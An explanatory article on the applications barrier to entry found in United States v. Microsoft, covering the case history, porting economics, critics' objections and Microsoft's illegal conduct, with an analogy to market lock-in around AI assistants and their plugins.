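# The applications barrier to entry in United States v. Microsoft and lock-in to a dominant AI assistant

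## What was United States v. Microsoft about?

*United States v. Microsoft Corp.* was an antitrust case that the US Justice Department and a group of states brought against Microsoft in May 1998. They accused the company of illegally protecting the monopoly of Windows, the operating system on nearly all personal computers. The trial judge agreed. He reasoned that users wanted Windows because so many programs ran on it, and software firms wrote for Windows because it had the users, so a new operating system with few programs and few users could hardly get started. He called this the applications barrier to entry. The same worry now arises about AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as outside firms connect their services to them.

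### The terms

An operating system, such as Windows on a laptop or Android on a phone, allocates the machine's memory and processor time and supports applications, the programs that do what the user bought the computer for. Applications use ready-made functions in the operating system, which they call through its application programming interfaces, or APIs. In *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), the D.C. Circuit, reviewing the case on appeal, gave the example of drawing a box on the screen. Developers could call a Windows API to draw the box instead of writing the code themselves. Windows had thousands of APIs, covering everything from data storage to fonts. A product that other firms build on in this way is called a platform.

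Operating systems have different APIs, so a firm that has written a recipe organizer for Windows must rework it to call Apple's functions before selling it to Mac owners. This work is called porting, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Findings of Fact*, the trial judge's account of the evidence, described it as slow and expensive.

Middleware offers a way around the applications barrier to entry. It runs on top of an operating system and has its own APIs, so an application can depend on the middleware and largely ignore the operating system. A web browser is a familiar example. An email service that runs in a browser tab works much the same on a Windows laptop as on a Mac. In 1999 this was mostly a future possibility, because no middleware yet had enough APIs to support, say, a full word processor.

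In economics, a product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Telephones have one because each new subscriber is another person to call. An indirect network effect works through complementary products. *Network Effects* gives the example of a standard for recording video. As more people adopt the standard, more programs come out in it, which makes each owner better off. Windows had some direct network effects, because people could swap files and employers could hire staff who already knew the system, but the District Court found that the indirect effect mattered most.

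A switching cost is whatever a user loses or must spend to move to a rival, such as the time it takes to redirect every regular payment after changing banks. For a Windows user in 1999, moving to a Mac meant buying a new computer, peripherals and applications, learning the system and replacing old files. The court concluded that very few people would switch to avoid a higher Windows price, because Windows made up only a small part of a PC's price.

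Multi-homing is using several competing products at once, such as carrying more than one credit card. Sellers can also multi-home, as when a shop accepts several cards or a developer offers an application on several platforms. This matters because a newcomer can then establish itself alongside the leader without first displacing it. But the OECD's *The evolving concept of market power in the digital economy* (2022), a background note for competition officials from mostly wealthy countries, cautions that having several apps installed is different from using them.

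### From complaint to decree

On May 18, 1998, the Justice Department sued Microsoft, and 20 state attorneys general and the District of Columbia filed a similar complaint. Both complaints centered on Netscape, a young company whose Navigator was then the best-known web browser. The Justice Department (1998) explained that Navigator ran on several operating systems and that developers could write programs to run on the browser itself. If enough of them did so, buyers would no longer need Windows in particular. The department quoted a 1995 warning from Bill Gates, Microsoft's chief executive, to colleagues that Netscape's strategy would "commoditize the underlying operating system". According to the complaint, Microsoft first proposed that the two companies divide the browser market. When Netscape refused, Microsoft used its hold over PC makers and internet providers to push its own browser,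 Internet Explorer.

Klein (1998), in *Statement by Assistant Attorney General Joel I. Klein*, likened Microsoft to a monopolist in CD players that forces customers to take its CDs as well. The government wanted Microsoft either to include Netscape's browser with Windows 98 or to unbundle its own. Gates said this was like making Coca-Cola put three cans of Pepsi in every six-pack, in remarks reported by The Independent. His comparison leaves out the point in dispute, which is that a browser company in 1998 needed Windows to reach most of its users, whereas people can drink Pepsi without buying Coca-Cola.

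Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia heard the case without a jury, over 76 days between October 1998 and June 1999. On November 5, 1999, he issued 412 numbered findings of fact, including findings on the applications barrier. He then sent the parties to a mediator, but the talks failed after nearly four months. On April 3, 2000, Jackson held in his *Conclusions of Law* that Microsoft had illegally maintained its Windows monopoly, attempted to monopolize the browser market, and illegally tied Internet Explorer to Windows. He rejected the charge that Microsoft's contracts with other companies amounted to unlawful exclusive dealing.

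As a remedy, Jackson ordered Microsoft split into two companies on June 7, 2000, one for operating systems and one for everything else, including the Office programs and the browser (Kleinbard and Richtmyer, 2000, *Judge orders Microsoft split*). He called the company "untrustworthy" and wrote that he had reluctantly decided on the split because Microsoft would not accept that it had broken the law. The split was to wait until Microsoft had exhausted its appeals.

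The break-up never took place. The Supreme Court declined to take the case directly, and on June 28, 2001 the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, ruled unanimously. It upheld Jackson's central holding that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly in operating systems, though it did not accept every act on his list as a violation. It reversed his ruling on the browser market and sent the tying question back for reconsideration. It also threw out the break-up order because it had not upheld all the violations behind it, Jackson had refused to hold a hearing on disputed facts about the remedy, and he had given secret interviews to journalists while the case was pending. The appeals judges found no evidence of actual bias, but they assigned the case to a different judge.

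Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly ordered the parties into intensive settlement talks in September 2001. By November 6 Microsoft had a deal with the Justice Department and, according to PBS (2002), nine of the 18 states in the suit. The public submitted 32,392 comments on it. Kollar-Kotelly had to decide whether the deal served the public interest, and she conditionally approved it in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States v Microsoft Corp* (2002), dated November 1. She issued a separate judgment for the states that had held out for tougher terms, and Directions on Microsoft (2002) described it as essentially the same settlement. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2002), entered on November 12, did not break up Microsoft and recorded no admission by any party. It regulated the company's conduct, for example by requiring it to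 disclose certain APIs and forbidding it to punish PC makers that shipped rival software.

The case took four and a half years, which is quick for its size, but the appeals judges were still uneasy about the pace. By 2001, six years had passed since the first conduct in dispute, which they wrote "seems like an eternity in the computer industry". By the time a court decides who broke the law, the market may have changed.

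### Why a monopoly alone is legal

The main charge rested on Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the basic US antitrust statute, which makes it unlawful to "monopolize" a trade. The government must prove that a firm has monopoly power in a definable market and that it acquired or kept that power willfully, as opposed to growing through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". A company that takes 95% of a market by making the best product has therefore done nothing wrong, but it breaks the law if it then holds its position by shutting rivals out. The Microsoft case concerned only how the company kept its monopoly, and the appeals judges allowed that Windows may well have won its lead fairly.

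Under the Supreme Court's definition, a firm has monopoly power if it can set prices itself or keep competitors out. Courts seldom get direct proof of it, such as evidence that a firm profitably charged far more than the competitive price. They usually infer it from a dominant market share protected by entry barriers. An entry barrier is anything that prevents new rivals from entering the market promptly when the dominant firm raises its prices.

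The second half of that test matters because a large market share does not by itself give a firm market power. Suppose one firm provides 95% of the taxi rides in a town. If anyone with a car can start carrying passengers next week, the firm cannot overcharge for long. If the town has stopped issuing taxi licenses, the firm can keep its prices high because new competitors cannot enter.

Jackson found that Microsoft had at least 95% of the market for operating systems for Intel-compatible PCs, the standard kind, and more than 80% even when Apple's Macs were included. Microsoft argued that even a predominant share does not prove monopoly power. The D.C. Circuit agreed, because a company's current share can be a misleading guide to its future share. But the court still ruled against Microsoft on this issue because Jackson had also found that the applications barrier protected its share. In his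 conclusions of law, Jackson held that the share and the barrier together created a presumption of monopoly power, which Microsoft had failed to rebut.

Microsoft also argued that software changes so fast that courts should demand direct proof of monopoly power in that industry. The appeals judges took seriously the economic theory that, where network effects are strong, firms compete for a whole market more than within it, and the winner may last only until the next wave of innovation. They saw no consensus among scholars on how antitrust law should treat this kind of competition. But they rejected Microsoft's argument because only rivals that could appear fairly soon limit what a firm charges now. Any company with a leading AI product could make the same argument today, with better evidence of rapid change.

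The applications barrier is evidence only for the first element, monopoly power. It is a feature of the market, and benefiting from it is not illegal. If a similar barrier protects an AI assistant, that assistant could become very hard to displace even if its maker has done nothing illegal.

### The two places an AI assistant can stand

An AI assistant is a product, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Meta's Muse, that lets a person talk to an AI model and have it act for them. The model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers fixed by training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and others keep them private and sell access. A plugin here means any third-party service or tool that an assistant can call, whether its maker calls it a plugin, an app, a connector or an extension. When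 a user asks for a table for four on Friday, for example, the assistant might call a restaurant-booking plugin to reserve it. The assistant calls the plugin, whereas on Windows the application called the platform.

*AI agents*, an opinion published by France's Autorité de la concurrence in July 2026, puts the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in this market at more than 84%. By the logic of the Microsoft case, the significance of that figure depends largely on what would stop a newcomer from taking the users away. The authority considers it easier to launch an assistant than to train a model, because a new firm can build on another company's model. It says growing is harder, and the obstacles include access to users, access to data and the cost of running the model.

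The same opinion describes two different roles for assistants. In one, the assistant becomes a platform, as Windows was. People reach other services through it, and the firms that provide those services come to depend on it. The Autorité reports that online shops now get less than 5% of their traffic from assistants, but that this share could reach 20% to 25% by 2030. It adds that an assistant that keeps a user's history becomes more personal and harder to leave.

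In the other position, the assistant is like Netscape's browser, a newcomer that must reach people through other companies' platforms. Large technology companies can build their own assistants into the phones, browsers and messaging services they already control. In a similar dispute, the European Commission has ordered interim measures against Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for competing AI assistants.

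An assistant such as ChatGPT is a platform for the firms that write plugins for it, and on an iPhone it is also an app on Apple's platform. The Microsoft comparison therefore raises two questions. Can plugins, integrations and switching costs entrench a leading assistant the way applications entrenched Windows? And can the owners of phones, browsers and messaging services keep a rival assistant, possibly a safer one, from reaching users?

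## How did applications keep users on Windows?

Microsoft's staff believed that people buy an operating system for the programs it runs. A 1996 marketing plan, which the Justice Department cited at trial, called operating systems "a means to an end and not an end in themselves". It is less obvious why someone who uses a few programs should care that a platform has tens of thousands.

Jackson found that buyers consider the programs they may want later as well as the ones they need now. Someone who buys a PC for letters and email may want to trace a family tree next year, or to try a different word processor if the first is irritating. Since programs tend to improve with each version, buyers also want a system for which new versions come out promptly. Owners of OS/2, IBM's rival operating system for the same PCs, had reason to worry about this. An internal Microsoft memo from August 1994 noted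 that Corel, WordPerfect and other large vendors were abandoning OS/2. It predicted that using the system would become like "eating a steady diet of stale bread", because users would soon have only old programs that nobody updated.

Almost all the cost of a program comes from writing and testing it before the first sale, since each extra copy costs next to nothing. That cost is also sunk, meaning the developer cannot recover it by putting the work to another use if the program fails. Developers therefore wanted as many buyers as possible, so in the 1990s they wrote for Windows first. James Gosling, who created the Java programming language at Sun Microsystems, testified that Windows outnumbered Sun's own Solaris system by about a hundred to one. Writing a program for Solaris took about the same effort as writing one for Windows and brought in about a hundredth of the money.

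Developers ported their Windows programs to other platforms later, if at all, and only when the extra sales would cover the cost. IBM took about a year and a half to port Netscape's browser to OS/2, even though it had the source code and Netscape's engineers were working alongside its own. Intuit, which makes financial software, gave up on a Mac version of QuickBooks and sharply cut its work on the Mac versions of Quicken and TurboTax. Jackson found that developers who did port often charged considerably more for the ported version, so the smaller platform had fewer programs, and they were often more expensive.

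These choices reinforced each other, in what Jackson called a positive feedback loop for Microsoft and a vicious cycle for its rivals. He found that Windows had more than 70,000 applications and a market share of over 95%, and that a new operating system with several thousand applications would still look like a gamble to users.

A rival could have broken the cycle if enough developers had moved to it together. But none of them wanted to invest in a system before it had users, so each waited for others to go first. Economists call this a collective-action problem, and it can persist even when the whole group would gain from moving.

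Jackson identified a "first-mover incentive" that worked against the barrier by drawing some developers to a new operating system. The first company to offer a tax program on the system, for example, would have no competition for the users who wanted one, and if the system became popular, the company would make large sales before any competitor arrived. But the incentive would disappear once every major category had a program. The system would then have one program of each kind, often not the one users knew, and could stall with a small share of the market.

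Microsoft spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year persuading developers to write for Windows. Jackson thought that if it stopped, a rival's task might become easier but would still take years. New versions of Windows did not face the barrier, because they ran the programs people already had.

### When does porting pay?

A simple model makes the developer's side of this easier to see. A developer ports a program if

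(rival's users) × (share who buy) × (margin per copy) > porting cost

Suppose porting a program to a rival operating system costs $500,000, each copy brings in $20 after expenses, and 1% of the rival's users will buy it. The developer needs to sell 25,000 copies to break even, so porting loses money until the rival has 2.5 million users. These numbers are illustrative, but any positive porting cost creates a similar threshold.

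Suppose 1 million enthusiasts will use the rival system no matter which programs it has, and 20 million people would use it if it had a full range of programs. If developers expect 1 million users, each would take in $200,000 from selling 10,000 copies and lose $300,000 by porting. Nobody ports, so the system stays at 1 million users. If developers expect 20 million users, each would take in $4 million from selling 200,000 copies and make a profit of $3.5 million. They all port, and the system reaches 20 million users.

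Both expectations turn out to be correct, so both outcomes are stable. The point between them, at 2.5 million users, is unstable. If the system has slightly fewer users than that, developers stay away and it shrinks back to its enthusiasts. If an identical system has slightly more, it keeps growing.

A better product improves a rival's chances. If the rival had 3 million enthusiasts, porting applications to it would be profitable from the first day, and the bad outcome would disappear. A newcomer can therefore overcome the barrier if it is sufficiently better than Windows, but being somewhat better may not be enough.

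Economists had worked out the general version of this before the trial. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of the theory, explains that self-fulfilling expectations make several outcomes possible, and that a network people expect to succeed will succeed for that reason. Competition between incompatible networks tends to be unstable early on and then "tips" to one of them, after which entry is hard. The survey also describes how developers could, in theory, avoid being locked in if they chose one after another. The last developer would port to the new system once all the others had, the second-to-last could count on that, and so on back to the first. But each developer has to trust the reasoning of everyone who chooses later, which is difficult when a system needs thousands of developers.

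The number of users a system needs before a program is worth porting depends on what share of them would buy it. On the same figures, a word processor that 10% of users buy is worth porting at 250,000 users, while a program for dentists that one user in a thousand buys needs 25 million. A small system can therefore get the popular programs and still lack the specialized ones, so dentists who need them stay on Windows. The same calculation fits the first-mover incentive. If 3% of users want a tax program, the first developer to offer one needs only about 830,000 users. The third developer, if it gets a third of those buyers, needs 2.5 million.

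In practice the threshold was probably higher than the simple formula gives. Ron Rasmussen of the Santa Cruz Operation, which sold a rival operating system, testified that developers saw no benefit if a sale on one system merely replaced a sale on another, so only extra buyers count. The risk of failure also raises the threshold. A developer who gives the rival one chance in four of reaching its target, and expects to sell almost nothing otherwise, needs that target to be 10 million users. John Soyring of IBM said that even when a port to OS/2 made economic sense, developers often thought the same programmers would earn them more by adding features to their Windows products.

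The rival could pay developers to port their programs. With 1 million users, each program in the example falls $300,000 short of breaking even, so covering the gap for 10,000 programs would cost $3 billion. The rival would have to spend that money before knowing whether the users would come. Franklin Fisher, an economist who testified for the government, thought that having to pay developers to turn away from Windows was itself part of the barrier. Jackson agreed that the payments would cost far more than the rival could expect to earn from them.

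### What happened to the rivals

Jackson tested his account against the operating systems that had tried to compete with Windows. The table gives his figures, except for the number of Linux applications, which comes from an exhibit by Microsoft's economist, Richard Schmalensee.

| Operating system | Applications | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | over 70,000 | over 95% of Intel-compatible PCs |
| Mac OS | over 12,000 | under 20%, even with Macs counted in the market |
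| OS/2 Warp | about 2,500 at its peak | 10% of Intel-compatible PCs at its peak |
| BeOS | about 1,000 | about 750,000 people |
| Linux | about 250 | 10–15 million people, most of them running servers |

IBM made the most expensive attempt. It launched OS/2 Warp in late 1994 and spent tens of millions of dollars courting developers. On the figures in the example, $50 million would pay the full cost of porting 100 programs. In 1996 IBM stopped courting developers and concentrated on selling OS/2 to businesses, mainly banks, at about two and a half times the price of Windows 98. In 1995, while IBM still had hopes for OS/2, it calculated that its own PC division would lose 70% to 90% of its sales volume if it didn't load Windows 95 on its machines.

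Apple had far more applications than IBM and covered all the common categories. Even so, Avadis Tevanian, who ran its software engineering, testified that most people would refuse to buy a Mac because they wanted the safety of the programs on Windows. In 1997 Apple offered developers a new operating system, Rhapsody. Its technology was attractive, but developers would have had to rewrite much of their software to use it, and they declined because they did not believe Apple would sell enough copies. Apple then added some of the same technology to its existing Mac system without requiring major rewriting, which greatly reduced developers' cost of supporting it and preserved their existing investment.

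The Rhapsody episode is perhaps the most useful evidence, because the porting cost fell while the company and much of the technology stayed the same. Apple was also in financial trouble and some developers feared it would collapse, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the porting cost. But developers' reluctance to pay for a rewrite is what the porting model predicts.

BeOS and Linux survived in niches. Be, Inc. aimed BeOS at people who worked with sound and video, and advertised it as a companion to Windows. Nearly all BeOS users also had Windows on the same PC, and Windows started by default. On the example's figures, 750,000 users could support a program if more than one in thirty of them bought it. But most of them could already run the Windows version, so a developer who ported a program to BeOS might gain few new customers.

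Linux had many more users than BeOS, but most of them used it on servers, the machines that send out web pages and store company files. Several software firms had announced Linux versions of their products by 1999, but Jackson noted that few others had followed. The head of Red Hat, a leading Linux company, said Linux was "absolutely not a viable competitor" to Windows and would realistically take 20 years to become one.

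This is consistent with Jackson's finding. He accepted that small operating systems could attract some developers and even make a profit, but claimed that the barrier kept them from drawing a significant share of users away from Windows. But these examples do not prove that a shortage of applications was all that held these systems back. Each had other problems, which Microsoft's defenders emphasized.

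### Volunteers and clones

Jackson thought there were too few open-source developers to overcome the applications barrier. These volunteers gave their programs away and did not need to recover the cost of porting, so they could write for a system with few users, and many of them preferred Linux. He thought a small group might produce a good browser or word processor, because so many people need one, but he did not expect volunteers to write, test and keep updating the large variety of other programs that users wanted.

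A rival could also try to make its own system run Windows programs by cloning the Windows APIs, that is, by writing new code that responded to the same calls. Existing programs would then run unchanged, and both the porting cost and the threshold would fall to almost nothing. But Microsoft kept adding to the thousands of Windows APIs, so by the time a rival had copied one set, Windows programs would be using the next. IBM tried to clone the 32-bit APIs, which Windows 95 and later versions used, and failed despite a massive investment.

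IBM's OS/2 could run many programs written for the earlier, 16-bit version of Windows, partly because Microsoft had licensed the code to IBM. This did OS/2 little good. Developers could reach the users of both systems with a single program written for the old Windows APIs, so they had little reason to write specially for OS/2. Microsoft offered this as an explanation of why OS/2 failed. The Justice Department replied that developers were choosing the APIs that reached the most people, which was the government's theory of the barrier.

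### Who needs 70,000 programs?

On appeal, Microsoft argued that it "defies common sense" to require a competitor to match 70,000 applications when any one person uses a tiny fraction of them. The D.C. Circuit answered with Jackson's point that buyers also consider the applications they might want later. Microsoft also cited OS/2's 2,500 applications as evidence that developers wrote for other systems. The judges replied that a barrier can discourage many developers without stopping all of them.

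The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a stronger version of the objection in a commentary. The figure of 70,000 came from John Rose of the PC maker Compaq, who was testifying for Microsoft. According to the commentary, Rose added that about 70,000 applications had come out over the PC's 17-year history and that some dated from DOS, the system before Windows. Amazon's website at the time listed 8,301 "productivity" applications. After removing duplicate editions and programs for other systems, the Cato Institute counted at most 1,300 distinct Windows desktop applications, excluding games and educational titles. It concluded that most of the 70,000 had never been separate products, no longer existed or were hopelessly out of date.

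Richard McKenzie, the economist who wrote the Cato report, estimated that fewer than 10,000 Windows programs were in use, according to a New York Times article that McCullagh (2000) forwarded to a mailing list in *Cato report disputes Judge Jackson's figures, from NYT*. The article also noted that Microsoft had not disputed Judge Jackson's figure of 70,000 at trial, which suggests the company may not have thought the number mattered.

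McKenzie was probably right that 70,000 was too high. But if it was, the 12,000 for Mac OS probably was too, and buyers care about the gap between the two. An Amazon search also misses the software that companies write for themselves. Tevanian testified that almost every corporation in the world had to run specific programs that existed only on Windows.

The Cato Institute went further and suggested that "a few hundred well-chosen applications" would satisfy a sizable segment of users. In a survey of executive MBA students in California, 84% used a dozen programs or fewer, but they did not all use the same ones. Suppose a rival has 95% of the programs people use, weighted by how many people use each one. If each person used twelve programs drawn at random, the chance that the rival had all twelve would be 0.95 to the twelfth power, or about 54%. Real lists overlap more than that, so the true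 figure would be higher, but a rival that lacks a small share of programs can still lose many customers.

In the same survey, 19% of the students used only the six programs in Microsoft's Office suite. These students needed few applications, but Microsoft owned all of them, so the number of programs someone uses is a poor guide to how easily that person could leave Windows.

The commentary also pointed out that a fifth of the US market would mean 20 to 25 million users and about $2 billion a year, which should attract many firms. With that many users, the program in the porting example would be well worth moving. But a rival would have those users only after reaching the good outcome, and the hard part is persuading the first developers that it will get there.

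The objection casts serious doubt on the figure of 70,000 applications but does little to weaken Jackson's argument. His argument requires only that the gap between Windows and its rivals be large enough to put buyers off the rivals, which could be true even if Windows had fewer than 10,000 applications.

### Was Windows just more popular?

Microsoft also argued that the applications barrier only reflected Windows' popularity. The D.C. Circuit replied that the barrier protects the dominant system "irrespective of quality", and so could keep out even a superior rival. Users may stay with the dominant operating system even if a better one appears, because the programs they want run on it, and developers keep writing programs for it because it has the users.

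Shortly before Jackson's legal ruling, Stan Liebowitz, an economist at the University of Texas at Dallas, called the chicken-and-egg problem a fiction in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Windows and the "Applications Barrier to Entry"*. He thought OS/2 and the Mac lost to Windows because they were bad products, or at least badly sold ones. OS/2 cost more than Windows, needed a more powerful computer, routinely crashed during installation and did not work with many printers. Macs were expensive, and Apple would not let its system run on other companies' machines.

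He also argued that chicken-and-egg problems are everywhere and that markets solve them. Cars and gas stations depended on each other, yet both became common, and people moved from vinyl records to CDs. In his view, entrepreneurs get rich by coordinating this sort of change, and a better operating system would have made someone very rich.

The government replied that these complaints about OS/2 applied mostly to early versions. Soyring testified that IBM had fixed many of the problems by the time of Warp and had cut the memory the system needed. He worked for IBM, so his testimony is not neutral evidence. But Schmalensee, testifying for Microsoft, agreed that OS/2 failed partly because it had too few applications. That seems about right. OS/2 had several problems, and the record does not show how it would have done with only one of them.

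The examples of cars and CDs show only that a large enough improvement can overcome a coordination problem, which is also true in the porting model. They don't show how large the improvement must be. A car was far better than a horse for many purposes, whereas a new PC operating system in 1995 might have been 20% better than Windows.

Liebowitz had better evidence from the market for applications. *Network Effects and the Microsoft Case*, which he wrote with Margolis, describes how Lotus 1-2-3 went on sale in January 1983 and was outselling VisiCalc, the original spreadsheet, by that October. Excel later displaced Lotus. Liebowitz and Margolis found similarly rapid turnover throughout the software markets they studied, the opposite of what they would expect if leaders were locked in. Under their demanding test for lock-in, a superior product must fail even though its benefits exceed every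 switching cost except the cost of getting people to move together. They knew of no real case that met it.

An operating system, unlike a spreadsheet, needs thousands of other companies to write programs for it. The Justice Department pointed out that, by Schmalensee's own figures, the leading program changed at least twice from 1981 onward in each of word processing, spreadsheets, databases and personal finance, while Microsoft led in operating systems the whole time. The applications barrier would produce this pattern, but so would Microsoft simply continuing to make the best operating system.

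Liebowitz and Margolis asked whether a worse product had beaten a better one, while the court asked whether Microsoft had power over price. Even if Windows was the best operating system available, the shortage of applications for other systems could let Microsoft charge more than it otherwise could. Schmalensee conceded that large PC makers had no other operating system to switch to, and that a price rise of 10% to 20% would have increased Microsoft's short-term profits. Liebowitz's objection is therefore a reason not to blame the barrier for every rival that failed, but it does not refute the claim that the barrier gave Microsoft power over price.

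### Did Microsoft face the same barrier?

Microsoft's most technical objection was that a newcomer's costs are not a "barrier to entry" if the leader had to pay the same costs. Microsoft had spent heavily to win developers for Windows, and it was still spending.

Economists disagree about what counts as a barrier to entry. In 1956 Joe Bain included costs that every firm in a market has to bear. George Stigler later rejected that view and counted only disadvantages that newcomers have relative to established firms. Suppose an airline needs $1 billion of aircraft to start flying, and established airlines can charge high fares because nobody else will put up the money. Bain would call this a barrier, but Stigler would not, because the established airlines had to buy aircraft too. Liebowitz and Margolis sided with Stigler. They argued that every entrant, early or late, has to persuade people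 to use its product, and that it is not clear why this should favor the firm that did it first.

The D.C. Circuit declined to choose between the definitions because it thought a barrier protected Windows under either. When Microsoft entered the market, no dominant rival had nearly as many users and applications as Windows later had. Microsoft could also include the APIs of earlier versions in Windows 95 and 98, so developers could move their programs across cheaply, while other companies could not freely include those APIs in their own operating systems.

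The second reply is stronger. Liebowitz had asked how Microsoft itself got past the supposedly impassable barrier, and noted that Windows took off only with version 3.0, the first that worked well. But most PC programs at the time were written for Microsoft's own DOS, and Windows 3.0 ran them better than OS/2 did, so customers could move to Windows and keep their existing software. Microsoft executive Ben Slivka said that customers "had to give something up in order to switch to OS/2", namely that software.

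The first reply is plausible, but neither side estimated what Microsoft had spent at the beginning and compared it with what a rival would need to spend in 1999. The government showed that Microsoft's yearly shipments of operating systems grew from 11.4 million in 1990 to 51.9 million in 1996, so a newcomer faced a much larger market with an established leader. Schmalensee accepted that a new entrant might have to spend more than Microsoft did to get the same attention from developers, but he had not calculated how much more.

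Bain's definition seems more useful for the case, because a customer facing a higher price wants to know whether a competitor will enter the market, and it doesn't help that customer if the leader once had to work hard too. But the barrier probably meets Stigler's test as well, because Microsoft, unlike its rivals, could carry its applications forward.

### When a large stock of applications helps a rival

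Llobet and Manove (2006), in *Network Size and Network Capture*, objected that a large stock of applications is valuable to any company that can use it. If a newcomer's system runs the existing programs, and runs them better, every program written for the leader also makes the newcomer more attractive.

In their model, a company sells a product such as an operating system, and its early sales lead to a stock of applications worth *S* to each user. A rival then arrives. Its product has an advantage *u* that does not depend on applications, such as a lower cost. It can use a fraction *c* of the existing stock, and it gets more out of the applications it can use, by a proportion *v*. A user values the rival's product over the leader's, before prices, by

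*u* + [*c*(1 + *v*) − 1] × *S*

Existing applications help the newcomer if the term in square brackets is positive and hurt it if the term is negative. If the newcomer can use 90% of them and gets 20% more value from each, the term is 0.9 × 1.2 − 1 = 0.08, so a bigger stock makes entry easier. If it can use only half, it has to get more than twice as much value from each for the term to be positive. If it can use none, the term is −1, and its other advantages have to outweigh the entire stock. Llobet and Manove show that a leader might even limit its own growth to avoid building something a rival would want to capture.

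The result is correct, and it means the applications barrier exists only as long as rivals cannot use the leader's applications. Jackson found that cloning the Windows APIs was practically impossible. For programs written to the newest APIs, *c* was close to zero, and the huge stock of Windows software helped only Microsoft. Microsoft itself had been able to use a dominant stock of applications when Windows took over the programs written for DOS. Its share was still above 90% a decade after the trial (Katz and Rogerson, 2009, *The Applications Barrier to Entry and Its Implications for the Microsoft Remedies*), though by then more and more new programs ran in a browser.

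## What did Microsoft do that was illegal, and what became of the barrier?

In the mid-1990s two new products, Netscape's Navigator browser and Sun Microsystems' Java programming technologies, threatened to let the same applications run on any operating system. Neither could replace Windows, but both were middleware, and Microsoft broke the law mainly by trying to keep them from spreading.

### Why a browser threatened an operating system

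In the porting example, moving 10,000 programs to a rival system at $500,000 each would cost $5 billion. If developers had written those programs to call Navigator's APIs instead, all 10,000 would run on the rival system with little or no extra work once somebody had ported Navigator to it. The D.C. Circuit noted that users could then choose an operating system based on its quality and price.

Java was another way to write programs that could run on different operating systems. A compiler translated a program written in the Java language into an intermediate form called bytecode, and the Java Virtual Machine on the user's computer turned the bytecode into instructions for that computer's operating system. Sun also supplied a library of APIs, so a Java program could avoid calling Windows directly. Sun needed to get the virtual machine and the library onto people's PCs, and in May 1995 Netscape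 agreed to include them with every copy of Navigator. Navigator soon became Sun's main way of reaching Windows users, so keeping it off PCs also held back Java.

Lemley and McGowan (1998), two legal scholars, described Java as a possible "meta"-operating system. They thought people would still gather around one standard, but several operating systems could support it and compete on their merits. They also saw a risk that the common standard might itself limit competition, since Sun owned Java. A Microsoft manager made a similar complaint, saying that no single company could be trusted to control a standards process. Meanwhile, Microsoft's lawyers were telling a court that letting PC makers choose which parts of Windows 95 to ship would destroy the benefits of a common platform. Lemley and McGowan thought Microsoft was choosing the argument that suited its position in each market.

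Gates wrote in 1996 that Netscape would keep adding functions to its browser until Windows and the Mac system were "all but irrelevant". But Katz and Rogerson point out that the government's theory did not require Navigator to do that much. Even without replacing the operating system, a browser could let applications run on a rival system and so help that system enter the market.

Navigator had its own chicken-and-egg problem, because developers would rely on its APIs only if a great many people used it. Microsoft therefore did not have to drive it from the market. Jackson found that the company set out to take enough users away from Navigator to "neutralize it as a platform". For this reason, a case about operating systems dealt mostly with how people got their browsers.

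### What broke the law and what did not

The D.C. Circuit applied the same test to each of Microsoft's acts. The governments first had to show that the act harmed competition, and not just Netscape. Microsoft could then offer a justification, such as a better or more efficient product. If it did, the governments had to rebut the justification or show that the harm outweighed the benefit. The judges focused on each act's effects and used evidence of Microsoft's intentions only to understand the likely effects.

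| Target | Illegal | Legal |
|---|---|---|
| PC makers | Forbidding them to remove icons, change the first start-up sequence or promote rival browsers on the desktop | Forbidding them to replace the whole Windows desktop automatically with another interface |
| Windows itself | Leaving Internet Explorer off the list of removable programs; mixing its code into the same files as operating system code | Opening Internet Explorer in a few situations even if the user had chosen another browser |
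| Internet providers | Giving them a place on the desktop if they promoted Internet Explorer exclusively | Giving them the browser free and paying them for each customer who used it |
| Software firms and websites | Giving software firms early technical information if they made Internet Explorer their default | Promotional deals with websites, which had no proven effect on Navigator's share |
| Apple | Making Apple favor Internet Explorer in return for continued Mac versions of Office | |
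| Java | Misleading developers, requiring software firms to use Microsoft's version by default, and threatening Intel | Building a faster version that was incompatible with Sun's |

PC makers mattered because the two cheap and effective ways to distribute a browser were to install it on new PCs and to include it with the software that internet providers gave their customers. Microsoft allowed PC makers to add Navigator but forbade them to remove Internet Explorer, which was often enough to keep Navigator off new PCs. Novices who saw two browser icons might phone the manufacturer to ask which one to use. These calls were expensive, so many manufacturers preferred to install only one browser. In March 1997 Hewlett-Packard complained to Microsoft about the cost of support calls and wrote that it would have chosen another supplier if it could have.

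Microsoft argued that it owned the copyright in Windows and could license it on whatever terms it liked. The D.C. Circuit said this argument "borders upon the frivolous" and compared it to claiming that people can't be liable for what they do with a baseball bat if they own it. The court accepted the copyright defense only for the ban on replacing the desktop, reasoning that a user who never saw the Windows desktop would get a drastically altered product.

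The judges were more cautious about the design of Windows. Companies often improve a product in ways that make it work less well with a rival's, and a court that punished this would discourage innovation. The judges still ruled two of the three design choices illegal, because Microsoft named no specific benefit from either. They allowed the third, even though it overrode a choice the user had made, because Microsoft gave technical reasons for it (the Windows help system, for example, used features that Navigator did not support) and the governments offered no rebuttal. The result depended on who had met the burden of proof, so a better-prepared defense might have saved more of the design.

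In judging Microsoft's deals with internet providers, the court distinguished attracting customers from shutting out a rival. Microsoft could give its browser away and even pay providers to use it, because a low price is normally good for customers and the governments had dropped their predatory pricing claim. But Microsoft also had exclusive deals with 14 of the 15 largest providers in North America. America Online, the most important, agreed to supply no more than 15% of its subscribers with any other browser. Microsoft's only explanation was that it wanted developers to concentrate on its own APIs. The judges said this aim was lawful but did not justify exclusive contracts.

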